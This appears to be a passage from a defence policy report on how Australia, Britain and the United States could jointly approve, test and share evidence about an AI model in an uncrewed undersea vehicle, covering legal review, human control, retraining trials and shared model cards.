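Each country would have to approve the same model under its own rules. Australia would need an Accountable Officer to accept the model's risks, and legal advice if it formed part of a weapon system. Britain would need an ethical risk assessment and a design that kept meaningful human control. The United States would need a legal review if the vehicle was armed, and perhaps its senior policy review.

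One country's legal approval of a military use of AI cannot replace another's. In an American contract, "lawful" refers to the obligations of the United States, which is not a party to Additional Protocol I. A use that American lawyers approved could still breach a rule that binds Australia and Britain, so a supplier's promise to allow any lawful use does not determine whether a use is lawful for Australia.

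Human control would be the hardest requirement to share. An undersea vehicle may be out of contact for days, so no operator can approve or stop each action. All three countries could accept control through limits set before launch, but Britain might want proof that those limits amount to meaningful control, while Australia's Accountable Officer would need only to find them appropriate. Designing the vehicle to the British standard from the start gives Australia the stronger safeguard at little extra cost. If the partners use the weakest standard instead, Britain may have to pay for changes later or leave the vehicle in port.

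The three countries would have to repeat the trials after each update. Suppose the supplier retrains the model every 12 weeks and a full set of trials takes six. If the countries tested one after another, the last would finish after 18 weeks, when the next version would already be six weeks old. If they tested together, all three could have the results after six weeks and spend the next week or two on their own decisions. The testers would have to agree beforehand on the conditions that matter to each country, because a model that works well in the North Atlantic might be much worse in the warm, shallow and noisy waters north of Australia.

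The partners could share the evidence and each still make its own decisions. Britain's internal guidance already includes a template for a model card (a short standard description of a model and its limits) and sets of questions for checking that a system is safe. Defence could use the British template for its handover records and add the test results, every known failure and the supplier's terms of use. An Australian officer who took over a payload from an ally would then receive the same information an Australian predecessor would have had to provide.

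A shared file would also reveal disagreements early. If American officials accepted one missed submarine in 20 and Australian officials would accept only one in 50, it would be much better to find out while engineers could still change the model than after the first vehicle had arrived. The file would also show what an ally had withheld. If a page is left blank for secrecy, the Accountable Officer knows what is missing and can refuse the payload, restrict its use or ask for a separate trial in Australian waters.
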